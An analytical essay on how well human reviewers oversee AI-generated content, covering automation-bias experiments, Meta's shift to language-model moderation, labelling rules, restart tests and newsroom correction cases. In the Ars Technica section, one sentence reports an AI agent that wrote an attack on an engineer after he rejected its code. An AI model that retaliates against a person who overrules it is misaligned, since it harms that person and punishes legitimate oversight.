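A platform that hires enough reviewers today may fall behind again later. In *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions that have to review a growing amount of AI-written material, Naito considers work that grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. He proves that the work must eventually exceed the capacity, however much room there is at the start. The time t at which this happens satisfies

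(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

where g is the yearly growth of the work, s is the starting capacity divided by the starting work, and a is the yearly addition to capacity as a share of its starting level.

Suppose the example publisher's normal work of 500 checks a day grows by 30% a year, and it hires one more reviewer each year, who can do 90 checks a day. Then s is 1.8 and a is 0.1. After three years, the work needs 1,099 checks a day and the reviewers can do 1,170. After four years, it needs 1,428 and they can do only 1,260. The work first exceeds the reviewers' capacity after about 3.3 years.

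If the publisher doubled its staff to twenty at the start and still added one reviewer a year, it would run out of capacity after 5.9 years. If it kept the original ten and halved the growth of the work to 15%, it would run out after 8.7 years. Naito's main practical point is that hiring delays the shortfall less than slowing the growth does, so he proposes limiting how much each person can submit, as the research site arXiv did in 2026 with a maximum of two papers a month.

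The proof is correct, but its assumptions don't always hold. In the example, each reviewer still makes 90 checks a day after several years. If better tools made all of them 10% faster every year, the publisher would have 6.5 years instead of 3.3. If they became 30% faster every year, the work would never overtake them. Naito also covers this case and shows that compound growth in capacity is enough if it at least matches the growth in the work.

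AI tools could plausibly deliver such gains for a few years, for example by finding the sentence in the source that supports each claim, but it's harder to see how the gains could continue. With gains of 30% a year, a four-minute check would take 17 seconds after ten years. A person can't read most articles in that time, so software would be doing nearly all of the checking.

Naito argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because a person who is accountable for the result would have to verify the software's checks. That's true if the person must verify every item, but an operator can audit a random sample instead. A sample of 200 gives nearly the same precision whether the pipeline releases 2,000 items a day or 20,000. Audit work therefore doesn't have to grow with output, although the work of handling complaints, appeals and corrections generally does.

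The other assumption is that the work keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito limits his argument to institutions, such as patent offices and journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. A publisher can produce less, but a platform can't control how much people post. It also can't fairly limit each person to a few appeals if its software keeps removing their posts by mistake. It can, however, reduce appeals by fixing their common causes, such as the Colombian cartoon's bank entry.

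## How well reviewers catch errors

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they notice errors. People who check a machine's work tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls *automation bias*. They may overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow advice that is wrong. Some people reject a machine's sound advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*, and the same reviewer can make both mistakes.

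### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how people report illegal posts when an AI assistant is sometimes wrong. Their 450 participants, all living in Germany, each went through a feed of 12 invented posts, two of which were illegal under German law. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. A third had no help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both assisted groups, the researchers made the assistant right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

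| Help from the assistant | Correct choices when it was right | Correct choices when it was wrong | Median time when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 3 min 24 s |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 3 min 56 s |

The 28-point difference in the third column is far too large to be due to chance, but the small difference in the second column could be. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were plausible, such as when the provision on incitement to crime was suggested for a post that was hate speech.

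On these figures, a single suggestion gives better results overall only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. Even above that level, the results can be worse than with no reviewer. If the assistant judges 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, people who see its single suggestion would correct 46 of its 100 mistakes but spoil about 120 of its 900 right answers.

That calculation shouldn't be applied directly to professional moderators. The participants were ordinary users choosing between unfamiliar laws, and people who see wrong suggestions half the time may treat the assistant differently from people who see them a tenth of the time. Still, the result means an operator can't assume that adding a person improves a fairly accurate system. The operator also can't rely on reviewers' written reasons to check whether it does. When Sekwenz and colleagues had two people rate the participants'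 explanations, the scores were about the same in all three groups and didn't fall reliably when the assistant was wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to a publisher's. In the study, 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value presented as the AI's answer, though the researchers had written the answers and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that didn't meet the definitions of a valid figure, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

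Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values, both wrong and right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. People who had expressed doubts about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than people who liked it. But every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made unaided, and the 31% may mostly reflect how hard the definitions were.

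*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers in Greece reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was attributed to an AI rather than a person. When it was too lenient, the attribution made no clear difference. The work and the score were the same under both labels, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the researchers wanted to test the usual reassurance that "a human will check its work". The experiment didn't involve content moderation, but if moderators behave like these teachers, they would be worst at correcting software when it has been too strict.

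*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training may have protected them from following wrong advice, but it doesn't seem to have done much to stop them from rejecting correct advice.

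The tasks differ too much to give a single rate of automation bias, but the results suggest that operators should avoid showing reviewers one confident answer with an approve button next to it. Reviewers could instead decide before seeing the software's answer, or read the case for and against it. In the German experiment, reading both sides took about half a minute longer. For the example publisher, whose checks take four minutes, that would mean roughly 100 fewer checks a day.

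### Does the person who did the work check best?

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations how long their human checks take. Every duration he gives is an editor's estimate. Two of the organisations, Schibsted Media and its newspaper Bergens Tidende, help fund his research centre, and he is preparing a grant application with the third, the local paper Fjell-Ljom.

At VG and the other newsrooms that use the same system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's headlines in October 2026. This rate doesn't show how well the second model catches errors, because a strict checker that rejects good headlines could produce it, and so could a lax one that is given many bad headlines. To find out, Schibsted would need people to judge a sample of both the rejected and the accepted headlines.

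At Bergens Tidende, a reporter takes three to five minutes to write a summary by hand, and from seconds to a couple of minutes to check one written by AI. The newspaper's development editor guesses that one AI summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and says that invented facts almost never appear. An AI specialist at Schibsted, speaking about AI-written content in general, told Trattner that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) are "surprisingly common".

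Trattner concludes that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. This is convincing, because the reporter already knows what a right answer looks like and doesn't have to open the source. The evidence doesn't show that the reporter also checks best, because the one-in-ten figure counts errors that reporters found, and nobody counted the ones they missed. Trattner also says he can't separate the effect of an informed checker from that of an easy task.

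Authors are also badly placed to catch errors that stem from their own misunderstandings. A reporter who has misunderstood a court ruling will approve a summary that repeats the mistake. Bergens Tidende has some protection against this because an editor also checks each summary.

The newspaper could settle the question at little expense by planting one error in each of 400 summaries, sending half to the reporters who wrote the stories and half to colleagues, and recording what each group catches and how long it takes. With 200 planted errors in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 80%.

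Even a favourable result would be of little use to a platform, because its staff did not write the posts they judge. The nearest equivalent to an author is a reviewer who knows the language, the slang and the local quarrels, and platforms tend to be short of such reviewers.

### Testing the reviewers

An operator can run the same kind of test on its own staff by adding items with known errors to their normal queue. Suppose each of the example publisher's ten reviewers gets four planted errors among the 90 items they check each day. This uses 40 of the 900 daily checks, and after ten days the publisher has 40 results per person. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 40 has a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. That interval is too wide to rank colleagues who score 70% and 80%, but pooling all 400 results gives a good estimate for the team.

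The publisher can then scale up its audit results, so that six defects found by a team that catches 75% count as eight.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants would score very well on a test made of swapped digits and very badly on one made of misapplied definitions. The queue also needs items known to be sound, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The software must remove the planted items after the check so that the operator doesn't publish test errors.

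Repeat reviews work without planted errors. Two people check the same items separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed:

total errors ≈ (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

If reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they found 14, so about one remains unfound. The formula assumes that an error one reviewer catches is no easier than average for the other to catch, which is seldom true. If there are 20 errors, ten easy and ten hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then each finds about ten errors, and about eight of those are the same. The formula then gives a total of roughly 12, which leaves out about eight errors, nearly all of them hard.

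Operators often report how often two reviewers agree, and a high figure can mean very little. Suppose two moderators each flag 50 of the same 1,000 posts, but only 10 of the flagged posts are the same. They agree on 920 posts, or 92%, because most posts are harmless and both let them pass. Two people flagging 5% of posts at random would agree on 90.5%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

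kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Even when reviewers really do agree, they can all be wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestion, because the suggestion can lead them all to the same mistake. So the second reviewer should see neither the suggestion nor the first reviewer's decision.

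Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk by former Facebook employee Dave Willner, even highly expert employees agreed only part of the time on what counted as child sexual abuse material. If experts keep disagreeing about the same type of post, the operator should probably rewrite the rule before retraining anyone.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

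Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only once the new systems consistently beat its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied Meta with moderators.

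Meta wrote that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much content soliciting adult sex as its reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old tools had covered about 80 languages. Meta also said that people would keep "a key role" in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but some of the people it banned that spring had their appeals rejected automatically.

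The change then happened much faster than "the next few years" suggested. By June, language models had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026) presents the 90% as a goal for all content review, and the article's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, turns it into a share of staff. But Wallace also limits the figure to some categories of violation, so the narrower reading is safer.

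In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports. The cuts affected about a tenth of its workforce, and Meta moved thousands of other employees to new AI departments. Reuters reporting quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes an internal plan that went further, shrinking many teams by 60% on the assumption that AI would do much of their daily work. The Financial Times' sources said Meta was mainly trying to help pay for its AI spending. Meta denies this.

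Meta employees have complained since at least June that the rollout of AI moderation is too fast, that the models block or hide harmless posts, and that the company lacks good measures of their performance. In November, several of them told the Guardian that moderation had become "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays that one employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, only to discover that they no longer existed. Another said that even people with contacts at Meta now struggle to find help with a difficult case. Summaries of the Guardian's report differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they lost half or two thirds.

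The second summary also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. But it can count only the takedowns it hears about, and angry users may have become more likely to report them.

Meta tells its critics what it said about the banned accounts, that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. A year earlier, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, it had claimed only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas".

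The 13% figure may well be correct, and the employees' complaints may be too. Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is a misleading measure because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases. Suppose reviewers decide 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and make 80 mistakes on the easy cases and 20 on the hard ones. A model that makes 47 mistakes on the easy cases and 40 on the hard ones makes 13% fewer mistakes overall (87 instead of 100), but twice as many on the hard cases. The employees complain about satire, reclaimed slurs and political speech in smaller languages, which are mostly hard cases.

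The average also doesn't show how many posts a single mistake can affect. If a model misreads a slang word, every post with that word is at risk of removal until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer who misreads it takes down one post.

Meta could settle most of the dispute with data it already has or could easily collect:

- Error rates for people and for the models on the same random sample of cases, split by language, by rule and by how hard the case is. Experts should decide the right answers without knowing who or what made the original decision.
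- Wrong removals and missed violations as separate figures, in numbers as well as percentages.
- How long wrongly punished users waited for a correction, before and after the change.
- Who the human reviewers in the comparison were, and how much time they had per case.

If people get 10% of cases wrong and the models get 8.7% wrong, Meta would need to sample about 7,900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need samples of the same size for each language it wanted to make the claim about. This would be a modest expense for a company that handles millions of posts a day.

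After Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, the company promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on their campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, Wallace reports. She also cites a finding by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that platforms had disclosed little about how they test these automated systems.

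The Oversight Board has asked for more disclosure since the start. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the March plan because it could reduce wrongful removals and moderators' exposure to horrific material. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones and to run regular audits based on real performance.

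In October the Oversight Board began a study that will produce guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how cases should reach a person, and how to audit the models. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, replied with examples of coded language, such as a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

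The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it can check the 13% figure better than any other outsider. But the access is confidential, and if the Board can publish only general principles, the public will still have to take Meta's word for the numbers.

### Can a required human make things worse?

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about automated decisions by requiring a human in the process. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Green also argued that requiring oversight that doesn't work does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets its makers and buyers blame someone else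 when it fails.

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification before the agency goes ahead.

One argument for keeping imperfect review is that it still corrects some errors. In the German experiment, almost half of the participants who saw a single wrong suggestion chose the right provision anyway, and a correction like that matters to someone whose post stays up because of it, whatever the average accuracy. This argument is good where a wrong decision by the software does much more damage than a wrong correction by a person. It is weaker where reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

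Another reply is that Green's evidence mainly concerns people who see a machine's advice before a decision, while a person who hears an appeal has information the software lacked, such as the user's explanation or proof that someone hacked the account. That seems right, and it's a reason to protect appeals even where routine pre-approval adds little, provided the appeal reviewer sees more than the same post and score.

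Green wrote about governments, which can decide not to use an algorithm. A platform with millions of posts a day doesn't really have that option, but it can still follow his proposal to test whether reviewers catch errors before citing them as a safeguard. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require this test, and people can be aware of a bias without resisting it.

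### The labelling exemption in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act also gives publishers a direct incentive to use human review. Its labelling rule, which has applied since August 2026, lets them leave the label off text that a person has reviewed.

The exemption has a sensible basis, because readers have less need to know which tool drafted an article if an editor has examined it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for editors if they fear that an "AI-written" label would drive readers away.

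A publisher gets the same reward for a fast check as for a good one. The example publisher's reviewers have 60 hours a day, and reviewing all 2,000 items at four minutes each would take 133. At 90 seconds each, they could finish in 50 hours and drop every label. The Commission's guidelines exclude a cursory sign-off but set no minimum review time or share of errors that a review must catch. Readers can't tell a careful review from a quick one. CNET's editors had supposedly reviewed its AI-written articles, but more than half of the articles needed correcting.

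Editorial responsibility gives publishers a reason to check accusations carefully, since they can be taken to court for publishing a false one. It gives them much less reason to catch a wrong interest rate or a misdated statistic, because such errors rarely lead anyone to sue.

A regulator could narrow the gap by asking publishers that claim the exemption how many planted errors their reviewers catch. A publisher whose reviewers catch nine in ten realistic errors has a fair claim to leave the label off, but if they catch three in ten, the label serves readers better.

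## Repair and restart

Before restarting a stopped pipeline, a publisher has to repair what the pipeline released before the stop. If the publisher knows how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out how much evidence it needs before the restart.

### Eight steps after a stop

The example publisher's new model misstated prison terms in court reports from Monday noon until Thursday noon, when the duty editor stopped the court-report template. The table shows what the publisher could do next.

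| Step | In this case | What goes wrong if the publisher skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner and a deadline | The court editor has until Friday noon to correct the reports | Everyone assumes that a colleague is handling it |
| 2. Find every affected item | Version labels identify 60 reports, and delivery records identify the copies | False reports stay up where nobody looked |
| 3. Correct or restore | A reviewer checks each report against the court's record | Readers keep finding the wrong sentences |
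| 4. Tell the people affected | The publisher writes to the defendants, newsletter readers and partner sites | An employer goes on believing that someone got five years instead of five months |
| 5. Find the cause | The model adds suspended terms to prison terms | Engineers repair a part that was working |
| 6. Change the system | New instructions, and a check on every number | The next batch has the same error |
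| 7. Test it | Reviewers judge new reports from the repaired pipeline | Nobody knows whether the change worked or broke something else |
| 8. Restart in stages | Five reports a day at first, then all twenty | Any remaining fault reaches the full audience at once |

The publisher should correct the reports before it looks for the cause, because people are reading them now and the engineers may need days to find it. But finding the cause can reveal more affected items. If the wrong terms came from a faulty court database, reports from before Monday may be wrong too, and the publisher has to go back to the second step.

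When a publisher removes an article, copies on other sites are easy to miss. OpenAI discovered that an operation run from Iran had placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under seven invented bylines. The Port St Joe Star, a Florida weekly, took down the column it had published. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, found what appears to be the same column still live at the Apalachicola Times, another Florida title.

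Correcting a page also doesn't reach people who have already read it. The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back* describes an Idaho brewery hurt by an AI-compiled list in the Idaho Statesman. Its sales have been down by 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and people still phone at least once a week to ask whether it is open. The list may not explain the whole fall in sales, but a correction has to reach people like these callers.

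On a platform, the third step includes lifting any strikes and bans that resulted from a wrong removal. Restoring only Chinx (OS)'s post, for example, would have left the artist banned.

### Ars Technica and the Washington Sun

On Friday 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had written an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, after he rejected its code. The story quoted Shambaugh as saying things he had never said. The site retracted the story in an *Editor’s Note* (2026) dated that Sunday, and said it had reviewed recent work without finding other problems.

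The reporter, Benj Edwards, explained that he had been working while ill and had tried an AI tool meant to extract Shambaugh's exact words from a blog post. When it refused, he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and didn't check it against the original. Ars fired him. It has since banned using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything the site attributes to a named source, Tobitt reports.

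The new rule fits the cause well. The old one banned publishing AI-generated material, but Edwards thought he was only collecting quotations. The review of recent work is harder to assess because the note omits how many articles Ars checked, and the site had at most two days to check them. To find out whether reporters follow the new rule, Ars could have an editor compare the quotations in a few randomly chosen stories each week with their sources.

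The Washington Sun bans the use of AI in writing and editing stories, and in December 2026 it said that "a number of recent stories" had broken this policy. It took some down and updated others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content", according to Editor and Publisher. In its statement, the outlet also said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat, but it didn't describe them or say how many stories were involved.

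Removing suspected AI text fixes the policy breach, but a false figure can remain if a person rewrites the sentence around it. Someone at the Sun would have had to check the facts separately, and the statement doesn't mention a fact-check.

### Silent deletion, corrections and replacement notes

A publisher can delete a false statement without comment, correct the article and add a note, or replace the whole article with a note.

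McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has a tool that rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the Bee used it for an article on sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, so writers don't always reliably check rewrites of their own work. The paper later removed the sentence without a correction, an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). A McClatchy executive said the article was factual and that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. Even so, some readers may have attributed the statement to the wrong woman, and they would not learn that from the article. The Miami Herald, another McClatchy paper, promises readers that it will be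 transparent about errors by people or AI.

The New York Times handled an error of its own more openly, though slowly. It had published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. More than two weeks later, the paper replaced it with words from a speech he had given and added a note explaining what had been false and how the error happened.

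Replacing a whole article with a note makes sense when little of the article can be trusted. Science magazine did this in September 2026 after discovering that an author had impersonated a real freelance journalist. In its note, the magazine explained the impersonation and said that two quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories, but that it had so far identified no specific errors. The Mississippi Free Press replaced a column by a fake author with a note saying only that the column "did not meet MFP's standards", although an editor gave readers a full explanation elsewhere.

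When other sites carry an article, the withdrawal note must appear there too. Associated Press' *STORY REMOVED* (2025), which had nothing to do with AI, appeared on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station. It gave the withdrawn item's date and stated that the item included an outdated editorial and that a new version would follow.

A correction note can do harm if it repeats a false accusation, but the publisher can say that an earlier version misidentified a witness without repeating the name. Silently deleting content hides the error record from outsiders, who then can't judge whether the pipeline is ready to restart.

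If an article breaks a rule on AI but nobody has shown that it is false, deleting it may be the wrong remedy. In June 2026 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted an AI-written opinion piece by Mario Voigt, the premier of the German state of Thuringia. MediaPost's *Two Top German Newspapers Publish AI-Written Articles* (2026) reports that Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer and supports the use of AI, called the deletion a "desperate attempt from the stagecoach-lobby to ban the automobile". A better objection is that voters lose the record of what a politician argued under his own name. The Financial Times kept a Harvard economist's column online and added a note that AI had condensed it, against the paper's rules. Adding a note seems the better remedy for an opinion its author still stands by.

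### How many clean items are enough?

A *restart test* is the evidence an operator requires before a stopped pipeline may run again. The simplest version asks for a run of items with no defects. As a special case of the daily audit's formula, the chance of finding none in n items at a defect rate of p is

(1 − p)^n

At a defect rate of 1%, the chance of 299 clean items in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So after about 300 clean items in a row, the publisher can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For other low rates, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate of one defect in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean items.

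These figures assume that reviewers catch every defect. If they catch 70%, the test needs about 430 clean items. If they catch only 31%, as in the hardest part of the greenhouse gas experiment, it needs about 965. Even that test would take the example publisher's reviewers little more than a day.

The clean run is a very strict test. The publisher tolerates defects in 1% of items, yet a pipeline at exactly that rate would fail 95% of the time. It could instead allow a few defects in the same 300 items:

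| True defect rate | Chance of passing if the limit is zero | Chance of passing if the limit is six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 97% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 4% | under 0.1% | 4% |

A limit of six defects keeps out a pipeline with a 4% defect rate and lets a sound one restart, but most pipelines with a 2% rate would also pass. The weekly audit would probably catch those later. A sensible compromise is to allow six minor defects but no serious ones, such as a wrong prison term.

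The court report template produces only 20 items a day, so collecting 300 new reports would take 15 days. The publisher can instead run the repaired pipeline on 300 old court records without publishing the results. It should choose the records at random and leave out the 60 that engineers used to find the fault, because a repair can work on those cases and fail on others. It should also rerun those 60 separately to confirm that the known fault is gone.

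Repeated attempts weaken the test, as they do with a circuit breaker's trials. A pipeline with a 1% defect rate has about a 40% chance of passing the strict version of the test at least once in ten tries. After each failure, the publisher should require a new repair and a fresh sample.

A platform can test a repaired classifier on live posts without letting it act, and have reviewers judge what it would have done. The platform needs to sample both the posts the classifier would remove and those it would leave up, because reviewing only the removals would not reveal violations the classifier misses.

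### Why test results can look too good

People work differently during a test when they know a restart depends on the result. Suppose 3% of the pipeline's drafts contain a defect. During the test, editors take extra care and fix nine in ten of the defective drafts, so 0.3% of published items are defective. A month later, with full queues, they fix six in ten. Now 1.2% of published items are defective, which is above the publisher's limit, although the pipeline hasn't changed. The inputs may also be easier during the test if staff choose tidy sources or the pipeline is handling fewer stories than usual.

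When the people counting errors pay extra attention, they find more, which has the opposite effect. The publisher can reduce both problems by putting unmarked test items into the reviewers' ordinary queue and counting defects in the drafts before editors fix them. It should repeat the count a month after the restart.

A staged restart also provides evidence from more normal conditions. For court reports, an editor could approve each report in the first week. In the second week, the pipeline could publish without approval while reviewers check every report the same day. After that, the usual audits would replace the same-day checks. This resembles a circuit breaker's half-open state, except that people judge the trial items. The publisher should decide beforehand which results move the template to the next stage and which send it back.

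### Apple's news summaries

Apple introduced AI summaries of phone notifications in October 2024. The phone condensed multiple alerts from a news app into a line or two under the news organisation's logo. In December, some BBC readers received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another summary turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested", as Willison (2024) recorded. Two more under the BBC's logo stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, before it was played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

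The BBC complained in December, and Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. Press groups objected that a label wouldn't make the summaries accurate, and another error followed, involving a Washington Post story. On 16 January 2025 Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that turned the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes the company describing the summaries as "temporarily unavailable".

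The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple kept summaries for other apps, now in italics, with a warning about errors and a way to turn them off from the lock screen. But Apple probably couldn't repair the earlier errors. Willison understood that a small model on each phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple may have had no central record of the false ones or of who had seen them. The BBC couldn't correct them either, since its own headlines had been right.

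Apple said it was working on improvements for a future update, but gave no date or standard they would have to meet. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Like CNET's condition, this is impossible to meet, because no finite test can rule out every error. If phones wrote 10 million news summaries a day, even an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 100 false alerts daily. To rule out that rate, Apple would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding an error.

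The summaries stayed off for the rest of the iOS 18 cycle and returned in July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. Users now chose during setup whether to turn them on for news and entertainment, and a warning in red appeared next to that option: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that news was the only category with such a warning. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that news summaries also looked different from those of other apps and that users could report concerns about them. The finished version of iOS 26 kept the feature.

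Letting people choose the feature means fewer receive summaries they didn't want, and a reporting option could alert Apple to a fault before a broadcaster has to complain. But the red warning appears at setup, perhaps months before a false alert, and iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no other explicit warnings after that screen. The warning also leaves readers to check summaries by opening the articles, which the summaries are meant to save them from doing.

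*AI summaries reactivated*, from heise online, asked whether the summaries had improved. The warnings and new settings don't show that they had become more accurate. Apple could have answered the question by publishing the error rates of the old and new versions on a random sample of headlines.

### Pauses with no end date

Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-written articles under invented authors. After Futurism exposed this in September 2026, the company stopped publishing "for now", according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). It had told Futurism earlier that it dropped the fake bylines in May and was still removing or correcting old articles. Tobitt reports that Google had apparently begun to suppress the company's sites before the halt. The company may therefore be waiting for its traffic to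 recover as much as for the corrections to be finished. Berlin's Tagesspiegel stopped running columns by its former editor-in-chief "until further notice" after he admitted using AI to write them, according to DW.

An open-ended pause is reasonable at first, while nobody knows the cause. Any restart date would be a guess, and once managers have announced one, they may restart on time with the fault still there. But the longer a pause lasts without a date, the easier it is to forget. The engineers who understood the fault change jobs, the records expire, and readers go without the useful part of the output. Someone may also quietly restart the pipeline for a new project.

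A fixed review date avoids most of this, as long as it requires a decision and leaves the owner free not to restart. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* describes how Business Insider set such a limit when it launched AI-written news stories as a month-long pilot. On the review date, the owner should restart the pipeline if it has passed its test, retire it, or extend the pause with a reason and a new date.

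The review date has to leave enough time for the test. If the publisher requires 300 new court reports, fewer than half of them would be available after one week. The publisher or platform also has to decide what happens if the owner misses the date. A court report template can stay off while a senior editor decides what to do. If a rule against violent threats is suspended, the platform needs reviewers to handle reports of threats until someone makes a decision.
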